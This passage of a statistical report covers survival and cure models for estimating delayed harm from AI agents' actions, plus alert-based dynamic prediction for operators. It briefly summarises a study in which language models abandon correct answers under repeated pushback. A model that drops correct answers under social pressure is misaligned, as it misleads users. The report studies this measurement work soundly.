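During the first 90 days, the models differ only in how fast the rate of harm declines. With 10,000 actions, they predict 51.3, 50.3 and 50.1 harms in the first 45 days for π = 10%, 50% and 100% respectively. If there are 100 harms in all, chance alone moves that count by about five. Separating π = 10% from π = 100% by two standard errors would take about 5,300 harms, or about 530,000 actions. Separating 50% from 100% would take about 47 million actions.

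Even those numbers depend on the lag being exactly exponential. A Weibull lag with shape 0.97 and π = 100% can match the first row of the table on both day 45 and day 90, but it implies 30% harm within ten years instead of 10%. Collecting more 90-day records would therefore give a very precise estimate of π, but the estimate would depend entirely on the assumed curve.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identifiability that help explain this. If the lag follows a standard family such as the Weibull, the whole curve S(t) determines π and S_u uniquely. But estimating π from real records also requires observation to continue long enough to distinguish harmless actions from slow ones. According to Maller and colleagues, stopping too early leaves the likelihood nearly flat, as in the ten-action example.

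This problem has occurred in cancer trials. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study by Othus and others that fitted cure models to six trials, each at an earlier and a later date. The early estimates of mean survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, and nobody could have predicted whether they would be higher or lower.

### What a plateau shows

The usual evidence for a never-harm fraction is a Kaplan–Meier curve that levels off above zero. For Boag's patients, it levels off at 30% (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%). The curve is flat from about 90 months except for one death at 120.6 months, so an analyst who had declared the remaining women cured at 100 months would have been wrong about at least one.

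A plateau is a long stretch without events while many cases are still under observation, and a curve can end above zero without one. The curve for the ten actions ends at 0.75 because observation stopped on day 60, and in the 90-day example the curve ends at 0.99 while still falling at an almost constant rate. Maller and colleagues note that a curve can also end above zero by chance when nobody is cured.

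Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend looking for fewer events per unit of time towards the end of follow-up rather than smaller steps in the curve, because each event makes a larger step when fewer cases remain at risk. In their example, a leukaemia trial with just over seven years of follow-up, the curve is flat for more than the last year. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve has no plateau.

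A long plateau doesn't rule out a later wave of harm. Suppose 3% of an agent's changes can cause harm, with the hazard of 0.0366 per day used earlier, and another 5% will cause harm when a certificate they depend on expires after a year. The curve is almost flat from about day 90 to day 364, and its height suggests that 97% of the changes will never cause harm, when the true figure is 92%. Only someone who knew about the certificates could foresee the drop.

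### Testing whether follow-up is long enough

In the 1990s, the statisticians Ross Maller and Xian Zhou formally defined follow-up as sufficient if the longest possible observation is at least as long as the longest possible lag among cases that will have the event. The height of the plateau then approaches the never-harm fraction as the number of records grows. If follow-up is insufficient, the plateau overestimates that fraction.

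Their test compares the quiet period at the end of the records with the time just before it. Let m be the time of the last observed harm and M the longest observation, so that the quiet period lasts M − m. The analyst counts the harms in a window of the same length that ends at m and includes the last harm. If there are N of them among n actions, the test statistic is

(1 − N/n)^n.

This approximates the probability of seeing no harm for that long if harm were still occurring at the earlier rate. A value below 0.05 is evidence that follow-up is sufficient. The expression is close to exp(−N), so getting below 0.05 takes at least three harms in the window.

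For the ten actions, the last harm came on day 40 and observation ended on day 60. Only one harm falls in the 20-day window that ends on day 40, so the statistic is 0.9^10, or 0.35, and the test gives no reason to trust the plateau. In the certificate example, if the last early harm comes on day 110 and observation ends on day 360, the window contains all 30 early harms. The statistic is then very small, and the test wrongly indicates that follow-up is sufficient.

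Even when there is no second wave, the test also declares follow-up sufficient more often than its nominal 5% error rate allows. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, review several attempts to correct this. A version from 2000 that uses the ratio of m to M does better but is still unsatisfactory. In 2023, Maller and others worked out the distribution of a related statistic, but in simulations the test based on it still wrongly declared follow-up sufficient too often, especially with longer follow-up.

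*Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) reverses the burden of proof by assuming that follow-up is sufficient unless the plateau's height differs clearly from an extrapolation of the curve. Yuen and Musta consider it safer to start by assuming that follow-up is insufficient when there is doubt, because wrongly trusting a plateau has worse consequences. For delayed harm, that mistake would mean declaring actions safe when their harm has not yet appeared.

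They also relax the definition, because no finite study could be long enough under an exponential lag. Follow-up is "practically" sufficient if at most a small share of the eventual events, such as 1%, would come after the study ends. Their test assumes that the rate of new events does not rise late in the study or afterwards, and it needs an outside limit on the lag.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 actions have caused harm by day 365, no lag can exceed 1,095 days, and the rate of new harms can't rise. If 1% of the eventual harms were still to come, about three would occur in the remaining 730 days. The rate on day 365 would then have to be at least 3/730 per day, or one harm every eight months. The analyst can call follow-up practically sufficient only if the rate at the end is clearly lower than that. Three months without harm would not show this, because there is a 69% chance of seeing none at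 that rate. With a million actions, the same calculation gives about 37 harms in three months, so seeing none would be strong evidence.

Pooling different kinds of action can hide insufficient follow-up, since the follow-up may be long enough for changed settings but not for merged code. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025) extend the test to such groups in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*. They find that requiring every group to pass separately is too conservative.

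Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also describe a rule of thumb called RECeUS, which has three conditions. A cure model must fit better than an ordinary one, the estimated never-harm fraction must be above 2.5%, and the ratio S_u/S at the end of follow-up must be below 5%. In the example where 3% of actions can cause harm, the ratio is 34% on day 30 and 4% on day 90, so 90 days would be enough. For the model with π = 10% in the table, the ratio is 91% on day 90. However, S_u comes from the fitted model, so the rule depends on the same assumed curve as the estimate it is meant to check.

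The same difficulty affects estimates of how much more follow-up is needed. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time in cure models* (2026) treats this estimation separately from testing, and uses the fitted curve to find the time after which few events remain. With an exponential lag, 95% of harms have occurred after three mean lags, which is 7, 37 or 73 years for the three models in the table. The 90 days of records therefore cannot determine how long to wait.

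### When an outside limit on the lag helps

An analyst who knows how an action causes harm can sometimes set an upper limit on the lag that the records alone don't provide. If an agent leaks an access token that expires after 30 days, and the only harm at issue is an intruder using that token, the lag from leak to harm cannot exceed 30 days. After following such leaks for 30 days, the analyst knows which ones were harmless and doesn't need a cure model.

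A limit that falls after the records end can still narrow the range for π if the rate of new harms does not rise over time. In the 90-day example, 1% of actions have caused harm. If the operator will delete all the affected code on day 180, the second 90 days can add at most another 1%, so π is between 1% and 2%. If the code will run for ten years, the upper bound is 3,650/90 times 1%, or about 41%. A limit helps most when it falls soon after the records end.

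The time limit for counting harm has to be based on how harm occurs. Advertisers can decide that a purchase after 30 days doesn't count, because the window is part of what they are selling. Doctors call many patients cured after five years, but Mudunkotuwa and colleagues warn that this convention is not the statistical condition for estimating a cure fraction. An operator who stops counting harm after 90 days is estimating F(90) and still does not know π.

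If no such limit is known, analysts can extrapolate the end of the curve. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) does this with extreme value theory, which describes the typical shapes of distribution tails, so analysts don't have to choose one curve for the whole lag. The method still assumes that the unobserved part of the tail follows the same pattern as the observed part. A certificate due to expire next year would violate that assumption.

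## Machine-learning survival models as evaluators of harm

The estimates so far describe whole populations of actions, but an operator often has to decide about a single one. This requires an evaluator, which gives a probability of harm before the agent acts. Most evaluators in this section are statistical models that take features x of a proposed action, such as the size of the file it changes, whether it can delete data and the agent's version. They return a curve F(t | x), which gives the probability of harm by any time t within the range it covers.

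The model's features have to be known when the agent proposes the action. A model that also uses the number of error reports in the following week will do well on old records, but it can't make the same prediction before the action is taken.

### Training on open records

To train such a model, the analyst maximises the likelihood, as in Chapelle's model for clicks. An action with Δ = 1 got to time Y without harm and then caused it, so it contributes the density h(Y | x)·S(Y | x). An open action contributes S(Y | x). Since S = exp(−H), the logarithm of the likelihood is the sum over all actions of

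Δ·log h(Y | x) − H(Y | x).

The first term favours a high hazard at the times when harm occurred. The second favours a low hazard on every day that an action was under observation and had not yet led to harm. An open action therefore counts as evidence of safety only for the days it was under observation. The same expression can also score a model's predictions on new records.

The method requires the censoring time C to be independent of the event time given the covariates x. The distribution of C then multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not involve the model's parameters, so the analyst can ignore that factor when estimating them.

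The ten actions from the start of the report led to two harms in 410 action-days, so a model with no features and a constant hazard h has a log-likelihood of 2 log h − 410h. This is highest at h = 2/410, which gives a 25.4% probability of harm within 60 days. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 25%.

Training an ordinary classifier on whether each action has caused harm so far again counts open cases as harmless. The classifier learns P(T ≤ C | x), the probability that harm comes before observation ends, which underestimates F(90 | x) if many records are shorter than 90 days.

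The error can also differ between actions. Suppose every action has a constant hazard and a 10% probability of causing harm within 90 days. The operator has followed the actions of an agent's old version for 90 days and those of its new version for 10. So far, 10% of the old version's actions have caused harm, compared with 1.2% of the new version's. A classifier that uses the version as a feature will predict a probability of harm more than eight times lower for the new version, although the two are equally safe. The censored likelihood avoids this error because it accounts for how long each action has been observed.

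### Cox regression

Cox regression, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, assumes that

h(t | x) = h₀(t)·exp(β·x).

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape and is the same for all actions. The model multiplies it by exp(β·x), where β·x is a weighted sum of the action's features. This factor does not change over time, so the ratio of any two actions' hazards is constant, which is called the proportional hazards assumption.

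The analyst can estimate β without knowing h₀. Given that one of the actions at risk causes harm on a certain day, the probability that it is action i is its hazard divided by the sum of the hazards of all actions at risk. The baseline appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

exp(β·xᵢ) / Σ exp(β·xⱼ), summed over the actions j at risk.

The partial likelihood is the product of these fractions over all harms. An open action appears in the denominators while it is under observation. Only the order of events matters, so the result would be the same if the second harm had come on day 50 rather than day 40.

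Suppose four of the ten actions could delete files, including the one that caused harm on day 10. Of the six still at risk on day 40, two could delete files, but the one that caused harm could not. If r is the hazard ratio for being able to delete files, the partial likelihood is

r/(4r + 6) × 1/(2r + 4).

It is highest at r = √3, or about 1.73. An estimate from two harms is almost worthless, but the calculation is the same for ten thousand actions.

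To get probabilities, the analyst needs the baseline cumulative hazard. The Breslow estimator calculates it by adding one over the denominator for each harm, which gives 1/12.93 + 1/7.46 = 0.211 by day 60. The probability of harm within 60 days is then 1 − exp(−0.211), or 19%, for an action that cannot delete files, and 1 − exp(−0.211 × 1.73), or 31%, for one that can. With r = 1, the same sum is the Nelson–Aalen estimate of 0.267.

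The proportional hazards assumption also lets the operator estimate risk over periods with no records. If the operator has watched an agent's new version for 10 days, Cox regression estimates the hazard ratio between the versions from those 10 days and applies it to the old version's baseline up to day 90. This works if the new version differs only in how dangerous it is, but not if its flaws take longer to cause harm.

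DeepSurv replaces the weighted sum β·x with the output of a neural network, so features can combine in complicated ways. Its training still maximises the partial likelihood, and the baseline comes from the Breslow estimator, as *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes. DeepSurv also keeps the proportional hazards assumption, as *Benchmarking Classical, Machine Learning, and Bayesian Survival Models for Clinical Prediction* (2025) notes, so the predicted curves of two actions never cross, however large the network is.

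### Accelerated failure time models and forests

An accelerated failure time model assumes that features stretch or shrink the time to harm. It has the form

log T = μ(x) + σε,

where μ(x) is usually a weighted sum of the features, σ sets the spread and ε is random noise from a distribution that the analyst chooses. If being able to delete files halves the time to harm, actions with that ability reach on day 30 the probability of harm that the others reach on day 60. The choice of distribution for ε makes T follow a Weibull, log-normal or log-logistic curve. The Weibull version also has proportional hazards, because halving every time multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^k.

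Accelerated failure time models use the full censored likelihood and give a probability of harm at any horizon, including horizons longer than the records. Beyond the records, the probability depends on the chosen curve, as in the earlier conversions from 30 days to a year. The standard versions also imply that every action eventually causes harm. To allow for harmless actions, the analyst can use the accelerated failure time curve as S_u in the mixture cure model.

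Random survival forests do not assume proportional hazards or a standard curve. The algorithm draws many random samples of the records and grows a decision tree on each. At every branch, it tests a random selection of features and splits the actions into the two groups whose times to harm differ most. Each final group gets its own Nelson–Aalen estimate of the cumulative hazard H. To evaluate a new action, the forest finds the action's group in every tree, averages those groups' values of H and converts the average to a probability.

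A random survival forest divides actions into groups, and it needs enough harms in the data for those groups to contain some. If 1% of actions have caused harm, a random group of 15 actions has an 86% chance of containing none that did. The forest also cannot estimate the risk of harm beyond the period over which actions were observed.

### Hazards in separate periods

Discrete-time models divide the time after the action into periods and predict the hazard in each. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of harm in days 1–30, 31–60 and 61–90, each given that the action has caused no harm before that period. The contribution of a record to the likelihood depends on how far it goes:

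| Record | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Harm in the first period | q₁ |
| Harm in the second period | (1 − q₁)·q₂ |
| Harm in the third period | (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)·q₃ |
| Still open when observation ends on day 30 | 1 − q₁ |
| Still open when observation ends on day 60 | (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) |
| Still open when observation ends on day 90 | (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃) |

Every factor is the probability of a yes-or-no outcome in one period, so the analyst can train an ordinary classifier by giving it one row per action and period instead of one row per action. An action that causes harm in the second period becomes two rows, labelled 0 and 1. An action whose observation ends on day 30 becomes a single row labelled 0.

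Without features, the best estimate of each q is the number of harms divided by the number of actions at risk, as in the Kaplan–Meier method. In the following example, 380 records end on day 30 and another 194 on day 60.

| Period | Actions at risk | Harms | q | F at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Days 31–60 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 3.0% |
| Days 61–90 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 3.5% |

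A classifier trained on the harm observed so far would learn a harm rate of 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%. If observation ends partway through a period, the analyst has to leave out the unfinished period or divide it. Short periods keep the resulting error small.

A neural network takes an action's features x and returns q₁, q₂ and q₃ for that action. These don't have to stay in proportion between actions, so the network can learn that one kind of change is dangerous in its first month and another in its third. This requires more data, because the network has to learn each feature's effect in each period from the harms in that period, and the last period in the example has only two harms.

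DeepHit, a neural network from 2018, predicts the probability that the event falls in each period, rather than the hazard. In the example, these probabilities are 2.0%, 0.98% and 0.49%. For harm, the model would also need a category for "later or never", which here has the remaining 96.5%. DeepHit's training adds a ranking term to the censored likelihood. This term compares pairs in which one case is known to have had the event first, and penalises the model unless it gave that case a clearly higher probability of having the event by that time. The ranking term can distort the probabilities, because widening the gap between cases reduces the penalty even when the predictions are already right.

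### What the concordance index measures

Researchers usually compare these models by the concordance index, or C-index. It is the share of comparable pairs of cases in which the model assigns the higher risk to the case that had the event first. A pair is comparable if the records show which case had the event first. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average and perfect ordering gives 1.

In the ten-action example, the action that caused harm on day 10 is comparable with all nine others. The action that caused harm on day 40 is also comparable with the five that went 60 days without harm, but not with the three whose records ended on day 20, because any of those might have caused harm before day 40. That makes 14 comparable pairs. A model that gives the highest risk to the day-10 action and the lowest to the day-40 action ranks nine of the 14 pairs correctly, so its C-index is 0.64.

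The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose three kinds of action have true probabilities of harm of 20%, 2% and 0.2%, and an evaluator predicts 2%, 0.2% and 0.02%. Its C-index is the same as that of an evaluator that predicts the true probabilities. But an operator who blocks every action with a predicted risk above 5% would let all of them through, including those that cause harm one time in five. A good ranking is enough for an operator who can review only the riskiest hundred actions a day.

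If the predicted survival curves for two actions cross, their ranking also depends on the horizon. A variant of the C-index by Antolini and others deals with this by comparing the two curves at the time of the earlier event.

### Whether complex models beat Cox regression

*A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data* (Burk, Zobolas and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models on 34 datasets, each with fewer features than cases. The study was neutral in that it did not promote a new model, and the software's maintainers could comment on its setup. The researchers tuned each model once for the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, and once for the integrated Brier score, which averages the squared error of the predicted probabilities over time. No model did significantly better than Cox regression on either measure. Many machine-learning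 models that matched Cox regression on the C-index did noticeably worse on the Brier score.

The study left out DeepSurv and DeepHit because the researchers could not run them reliably. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, tested both, along with three other neural networks, three tree-based models and two versions of Cox regression. Their 49 datasets ranged from 26 to 100,000 cases, with more than 95% of cases censored in some. They argue that the usual conclusion in favour of Cox regression holds only for some kinds of data. Neural networks and tree-based models improved with larger samples, but the neural networks did notably worse when there were many features relative to the number of cases.

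Dening and colleagues also found that choosing the settings of neural networks and tree-based models by the Brier score instead of the C-index made the predicted probabilities substantially more accurate and hardly affected the ranking. Event times were harder to predict. Models tuned on either measure predicted them better than a Kaplan–Meier curve, which ignores all features, only about half the time. Models tuned directly to reduce the error in predicted time beat the curve 72% of the time.

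For an operator with few recorded harms, Cox regression is still the sensible starting point. Burk and colleagues required at least 100 events in every dataset, and the three-period example above has 28. Even a log of a million actions contains little information about which features lead to harm if it records only 28 harms.

Neither benchmark covers tabular foundation models, which learn from many datasets and then take a new dataset as input instead of training on it. *SurvICL* (2026) tests four such models for survival analysis.

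### Predicting when a conversation goes wrong

No study has yet trained machine-learning survival models on harm from AI actions, and the closest have used stand-in events. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied how long language models keep to a correct answer under pressure. They asked nine language models 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was right. They then challenged that answer in up to eight follow-up messages. The event was the first inconsistent answer, and conversations without one by round 8 were censored. The data cover 36,951 turns.

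Li and colleagues trained the survival models on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. Their features included the subject, the difficulty, the language model and several measures of how far the topic had drifted.

| Model | C-index | Integrated Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cox regression, two versions | 0.861–0.868 | 0.343–0.344 |
| Accelerated failure time, six versions | 0.869–0.874 | 0.175–0.187 |
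| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The models were about equally good at ranking conversations, but Cox regression's probabilities had errors nearly twice as large. Li and colleagues attribute this to the proportional hazards assumption, which failed a statistical test for the key drift features. An abrupt change of topic between messages raised the hazard by a factor that varied over the conversation.

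The size of that difference is questionable. The log-normal model's Brier score at round 8 was 0.000, which would mean that it predicted every conversation's outcome correctly and with certainty. But in the monitoring test described below, 52 of 140 conversations had not failed by round 8, and a model with a C-index of 0.87 could not separate them perfectly from the rest. A likely explanation is that the calculation left out the conversations censored at round 8 or counted them as failures. Either way, a model that predicted certain failure for every conversation would wrongly get a perfect score.

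The scores at round 4 do not have this problem, because censoring happened only at round 8. They also show more clearly the gap between the models' rankings and their probability estimates. Every model scored between 0.258 and 0.366, while giving each conversation a 50% chance of failure would have scored 0.25.

The accelerated failure time models also used summaries of drift for each conversation. If these summaries include turns after the point of prediction, the models used information that an evaluator would not yet have. This could explain part of the finding that conversations with more accumulated drift lasted longer, because longer conversations have more turns in which to accumulate drift.

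Li and colleagues then used an accelerated failure time model to raise an alert when the probability of failure within the next two rounds passed a threshold. The model raised an alert before failure in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, and a false alert in 19% of the 52 that did not. A simpler rule based on drift alone caught 62% of the failures and raised false alerts in 32% of the conversations that did not fail.

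### Predicting changes to agents' code

In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tried to predict, at the time of merging, whether and when later commits would modify files that coding agents had changed. Modification is a weak proxy for harm, because developers also modify code to add features.

For the first question, the researchers used 6,661 files from 155 open-source repositories. Later commits had modified 79.7% of these files by the end of 2025. The researchers trained eight kinds of classifier on the words in each file's code and tested them on repositories left out of the training data. They measured performance by the AUC, the yes-or-no counterpart of the C-index. The AUC is the share of pairs of one modified and one unmodified file in which the modified file has the higher score. The best classifiers reached about 0.70, while a logistic regression that used only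 the file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months reached 0.78.

Timing was much harder to predict. For the 6,278 modified files with the necessary data, the researchers tried to predict whether the first modification came within a day, within a week, within a month or later. Their features included the file's age and recent changes, and the number of open change requests in the project. The best models had a macro F1 of 0.31, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.25. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each of the four categories and weights the categories equally.

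Neither prediction gives a curve F(t). The first uses a label fixed on 31 December 2025, so files merged in early 2025 had many more months to be modified than files merged in July. The second leaves out every file that was still unmodified on that date. A single discrete-time hazard model could have made both predictions using all the files, though it would not necessarily have predicted the timing any better. The result for file size and recent changes suggests that any elaborate evaluator of harm should first have to beat a model with two or three obvious features.

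### Language models as survival estimators

A language model could read a proposed code change and estimate its risk without records of past harm. So far, researchers have tested how well language models estimate patients' survival.

In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol short written descriptions of patients with five kinds of cancer, from two US sources. They asked the model, without training it for the task, to estimate the probability of survival at half-year intervals up to ten years. They compared it with random survival forests trained separately for each cancer and source.

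Its errors in predicted survival time were often close to those of the forests. For lung cancer in one source, the average error was 2.35 years, against 2.16 for the forest, and for prostate cancer it was 5.52 against 6.58. But its C-index was lower in all ten groups of patients, and it increasingly underestimated survival at longer horizons. It also failed a statistical test of calibration in all ten groups, according to the table of results, while the forests passed in six. (The discussion section describes the language model as well calibrated in two groups, which contradicts the table.)

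In *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on comparable pairs of patients to predict which patient would have the event first. This method can use censored patients without knowing when their events would occur. A new patient's risk score is the share of 50 reference patients who the model predicts will have the event later than the new patient.

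Wei and colleagues tested the method on deaths among 9,928 intensive-care patients and on fractures among 11,522 people who had received bone scans. With Llama 3.1-8B, the C-index was 0.776 for deaths and 0.742 for fractures, compared with 0.753 and 0.737 for Cox regression. The confidence intervals overlapped for both outcomes.

A risk score of 0.9 means that the patient ranks above 90% of the reference patients. This would be equally true if the overall risk were ten times lower, so the score is not a probability of harm at any horizon. An analyst could turn such scores into probabilities by using them as a feature in Cox regression, but this again requires harm records, because the baseline hazard is estimated from recorded events.

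GPT-5.6-Sol's results for cancer probably would not carry over to AI actions. Doctors have published survival statistics for cancer for decades, and a language model can learn typical survival times from them. Nobody has published comparable statistics on how often merged code or changed settings cause harm, or how long the harm takes to appear.

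## Updating the risk from monitoring signals

An evaluator's probability of harm uses only what the operator knows before the agent acts. Once the merged code is running or the message has gone out, error rates may rise, alerts may fire and complaints may come in. Statisticians call a forecast that takes in such evidence as it arrives a dynamic prediction. On day s it gives

P(T ≤ s + w | T > s, signals up to day s),

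which is the probability that an action that has caused no harm by day s will do so within the next w days. Without any signals, this is the remaining risk from earlier, (F(τ) − F(s))/S(s), with τ = s + w.

Most of the methods come from medicine, where doctors repeat the same measurement on a patient for years. Ferrer, Putter and Proust-Lima (2017), in *Individual dynamic predictions using landmarking and joint modelling*, describe two men, A and B, who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Doctors regularly measured their PSA, a blood protein whose rise after treatment is a warning of recurrence. For well over a year the two men had similar readings, and B had the higher predicted risk because his cancer had looked worse at the start. A year later, A's PSA had risen sharply while B's was still falling, and every model gave A at least a 70% probability of recurrence and B at most 11%. A's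 cancer came back three years after treatment, while B had no recurrence in 13 years of follow-up. The example shows how later readings can reverse a ranking based on what was known at the start, though two patients provide little evidence of the models' accuracy in general.

### An alert on day 30

Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are faulty. Each faulty action has a constant hazard of 1/60 per day, and sound actions never cause harm. A faulty action therefore has a 1 − exp(−60/60), or 63.2%, probability of causing harm within 60 days. At the outset, an action of unknown type has a 0.05 × 63.2%, or 3.2%, probability of causing harm in that period.

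Of 10,000 actions, 500 are faulty. By day 30, 197 of these have caused harm and the other 303, or exp(−30/60) = 60.7%, have not. By then, the operator's monitor has raised an alert for 60% of those 303 and for 5% of the 9,500 sound actions. Because a constant hazard is memoryless, each of the 303 still has a 63.2% probability of causing harm in the next 60 days.

| On day 30 | Faulty, no harm yet | Sound | Share faulty | Harms in the next 60 days | Risk |
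|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 182 | 475 | 27.7% | 115 | 17.5% |
| No alert | 121 | 9,025 | 1.3% | 77 | 0.8% |
| All | 303 | 9,500 | 3.1% | 192 | 2.0% |

Thirty days without harm lower the 60-day risk from 3.2% to 2.0%, even if the operator ignores the monitor. An alert raises it to 17.5%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.8%. The same update can be calculated with odds. After the 30 days, but before the operator looks at the monitor, the odds that an action is faulty are 303 to 9,500. An alert multiplies these odds by 12, because it is 12 times as likely for a faulty action as for a sound one (60% against 5%).

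An action with an alert is still more likely to be sound than faulty. Actions without an alert cause 40% of the harms in the next 60 days because there are so many of them. The alerts also come too late for the 197 actions that caused harm in the first month. An operator who checked the monitor only on day 30 and reverted every action with an alert would prevent 115 of the 388 harms expected by day 90.

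### Joint models

In this example, a hidden property of the action, whether it is faulty, affects both the alert and the harm. A joint model applies the same idea to readings that change over time, such as the error rate of a service that runs the merged code. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data* (Tsiatis and Davidian, 2004) describes such a model as two linked submodels.

The first describes the signal. A reading v(t) is the sum of an underlying path m(t) and random noise e(t). The path might be a straight line,

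m(t) = b₀ + b₁t,

where every action has its own starting level b₀ and slope b₁. Statisticians call b₀ and b₁ random effects, and usually assume that they follow a normal distribution across actions. The second submodel is a Cox regression in which the hazard depends on the underlying path instead of the noisy reading:

h(t | x) = h₀(t)·exp(β·x + α·m(t)).

If α is log 2, for example, an action whose path is one unit higher has twice the hazard.

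Nobody observes b₀ and b₁, so the analyst averages over them. Writing b for the pair, each action contributes

∫ p(readings | b) · h(Y | b)^Δ · exp(−H(Y | b)) · p(b) db

to the likelihood. The first factor measures how well the path fits the readings. The next two are the censored likelihood from the previous section, and the last is the share of actions with such a path. The analyst chooses all the parameters together to maximise the product over actions.

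Fitting the two parts together matters because the readings stop when harm occurs. Actions whose error rates climb steeply tend to cause harm early and leave few readings, so fitting the paths on their own can underestimate how fast errors usually rise. Tsiatis and Davidian describe the same problem in HIV trials, where the sickest patients drop out or die first. Estimating the paths first and then putting them into a Cox regression reduces the bias but does not remove it.

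*Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (Rizopoulos, Murawska and colleagues, 2013) shows how to get a prediction from the fitted model. The analyst draws many plausible values of b for the action, given its readings and the absence of harm up to day s. For each value, the analyst calculates the probability of harm by day s + w, 1 − S(s + w | b)/S(s | b), and averages the results. The analyst also draws the model's parameters at random to account for the uncertainty in them.

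Suppose an action's hazard on day 30 is 0.001 per day, α is log 2, the baseline is constant and the signal's path rises by one unit every 30 days. The hazard then doubles by day 60 and doubles again by day 90. The cumulative hazard from day 30 to day 90 is 0.130, which gives a 12.2% probability of harm. With a flat path, the cumulative hazard would be 0.06 and the probability 5.8%. The prediction depends on the signal's future path as well as its current level, so its accuracy depends on the assumed shape of that path.

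The analyst must also decide which aspect of the path affects the hazard. Rizopoulos and colleagues list the current level, the slope and the total so far, among others. For a memory leak, the slope may matter most, while for a setting that slowly corrupts records, the total may matter most. A wrong choice can make predictions less accurate. When Ferrer and colleagues simulated data in which the slope strongly affected the risk and then left the slope out of the joint model, the prediction error more than tripled in one of their comparisons.

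### Why the latest reading understates the association

A simpler approach puts the latest reading directly into a Cox regression and replaces it when a new one arrives. This assumes that the signal stays constant between readings and that the readings contain no error, as Arisido, Antolini and colleagues (2019) point out in *Joint model robustness compared with the time-varying covariate Cox model*.

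Suppose the underlying signal m has variance V across actions, the noise adds variance N, and both are normal. An unusually high reading is probably due partly to noise, so the expected value of m for an action with reading v is only a fraction λ = V/(V + N) of the way from the overall mean to v. As long as harm is rare, the average hazard among actions with reading v is proportional to exp(αλv), so the regression estimates αλ instead of α. If the noise varies as much as the signal, λ is one half, and a one-unit rise in m that doubles the hazard appears to raise it by only 41%.

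Out-of-date readings add to the problem. Tsiatis and Davidian simulated 200 trials of 200 patients each, with a true α of −1 and readings that grew further apart as the trial went on. Using the latest reading gave an average estimate of about −0.82, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 25% to 31% of trials, depending on how the patients' paths varied. The joint model's average estimates were between −1.00 and −1.01, and its intervals contained the true value in about 95% of trials.

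Noise in a single signal usually biases its estimated effect towards zero, but when several signals are correlated, noise in one can bias the estimated effect of another in either direction.

A reduced coefficient can still be right for prediction. An operator whose future readings will be equally noisy needs the association between the reading and harm, which is αλ. The bias matters when someone interprets the coefficient as the effect of the underlying error rate, or uses it after the monitor's noise level has changed. Separately, this regression gives only the current hazard, and predicting the next 60 days would require future readings.

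### Landmarking

Landmarking avoids the need for future readings by starting the clock on a fixed day, the landmark, as in the correction for immortal time. Van Houwelingen (2007), in *Dynamic Prediction by Landmarking in Event History Analysis*, advocates it as a way to update predictions during follow-up. For a 60-day prediction on day 30, the analyst:

- keeps only the actions that are still under observation on day 30 and have caused no harm;
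- uses each action's latest reading as an ordinary feature, alongside those known from the start;
- fits a Cox regression to the harms between day 30 and day 90.

For predictions on day 60, the analyst repeats this with the actions that remain. Van Houwelingen also links the separate models by letting their coefficients change smoothly with the landmark day, which makes the estimates less erratic.

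In the alert example, an analyst can use landmarking to estimate the risk without modelling actions as faulty or sound. If all the records run to day 90, the analyst counts 115 harms among the 657 actions with an alert, a risk of 17.5%. If some records end earlier, a Kaplan–Meier estimate that starts on day 30 estimates the same risk, assuming independent censoring.

The basic version of landmarking discards all readings before the latest one, though the analyst can add the recent slope as a feature or estimate the current level from all the readings so far. Separate models for different days can also give inconsistent predictions. In the alert example, the probability of harm by day 90 is 3.9% at the outset. This equals, as it must, the 2.0% probability of harm by day 30 plus the probability of harm between days 30 and 90 implied by the day-30 predictions. A joint model guarantees this equality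 because it uses one description of the whole process, but separately fitted landmark models don't.

### Which method predicts better

Rizopoulos and colleagues compared joint models with landmarking on 285 patients with transplanted heart valves, using pressure measurements to predict death or a repeat operation between 7.5 and 9.5 years after surgery. With the current level as the signal, the average error was 0.173 for the joint model and 0.189 for landmarking. Joint models also did better in most of the simulations. But the simulations favoured them, because the researchers generated the data from joint models and gave the fitted joint models the correct shape for the signal's path over time.

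Ferrer and colleagues made the test harder by introducing specific mistakes. In each of four situations, they fitted both methods to 500 simulated samples of 1,000 patients.

| Mistake in the fitted models | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Joint model more accurate |
| Leaving out the slope of the signal | Both much worse, joint model still ahead |
| Wrongly assuming proportional hazards | About equal |
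| Assuming a straight path when the real one bends sharply | Landmarking much better at 1, 3 and 5 years, about equal at 8 |

In an additional test, a slight error in the shape of the path removed almost all of the joint model's advantage. As a compromise, *Landmarking 2.0* (Putter and van Houwelingen, 2021) uses the readings before the landmark to predict the signal's expected path afterwards, then puts that path into a Cox regression.

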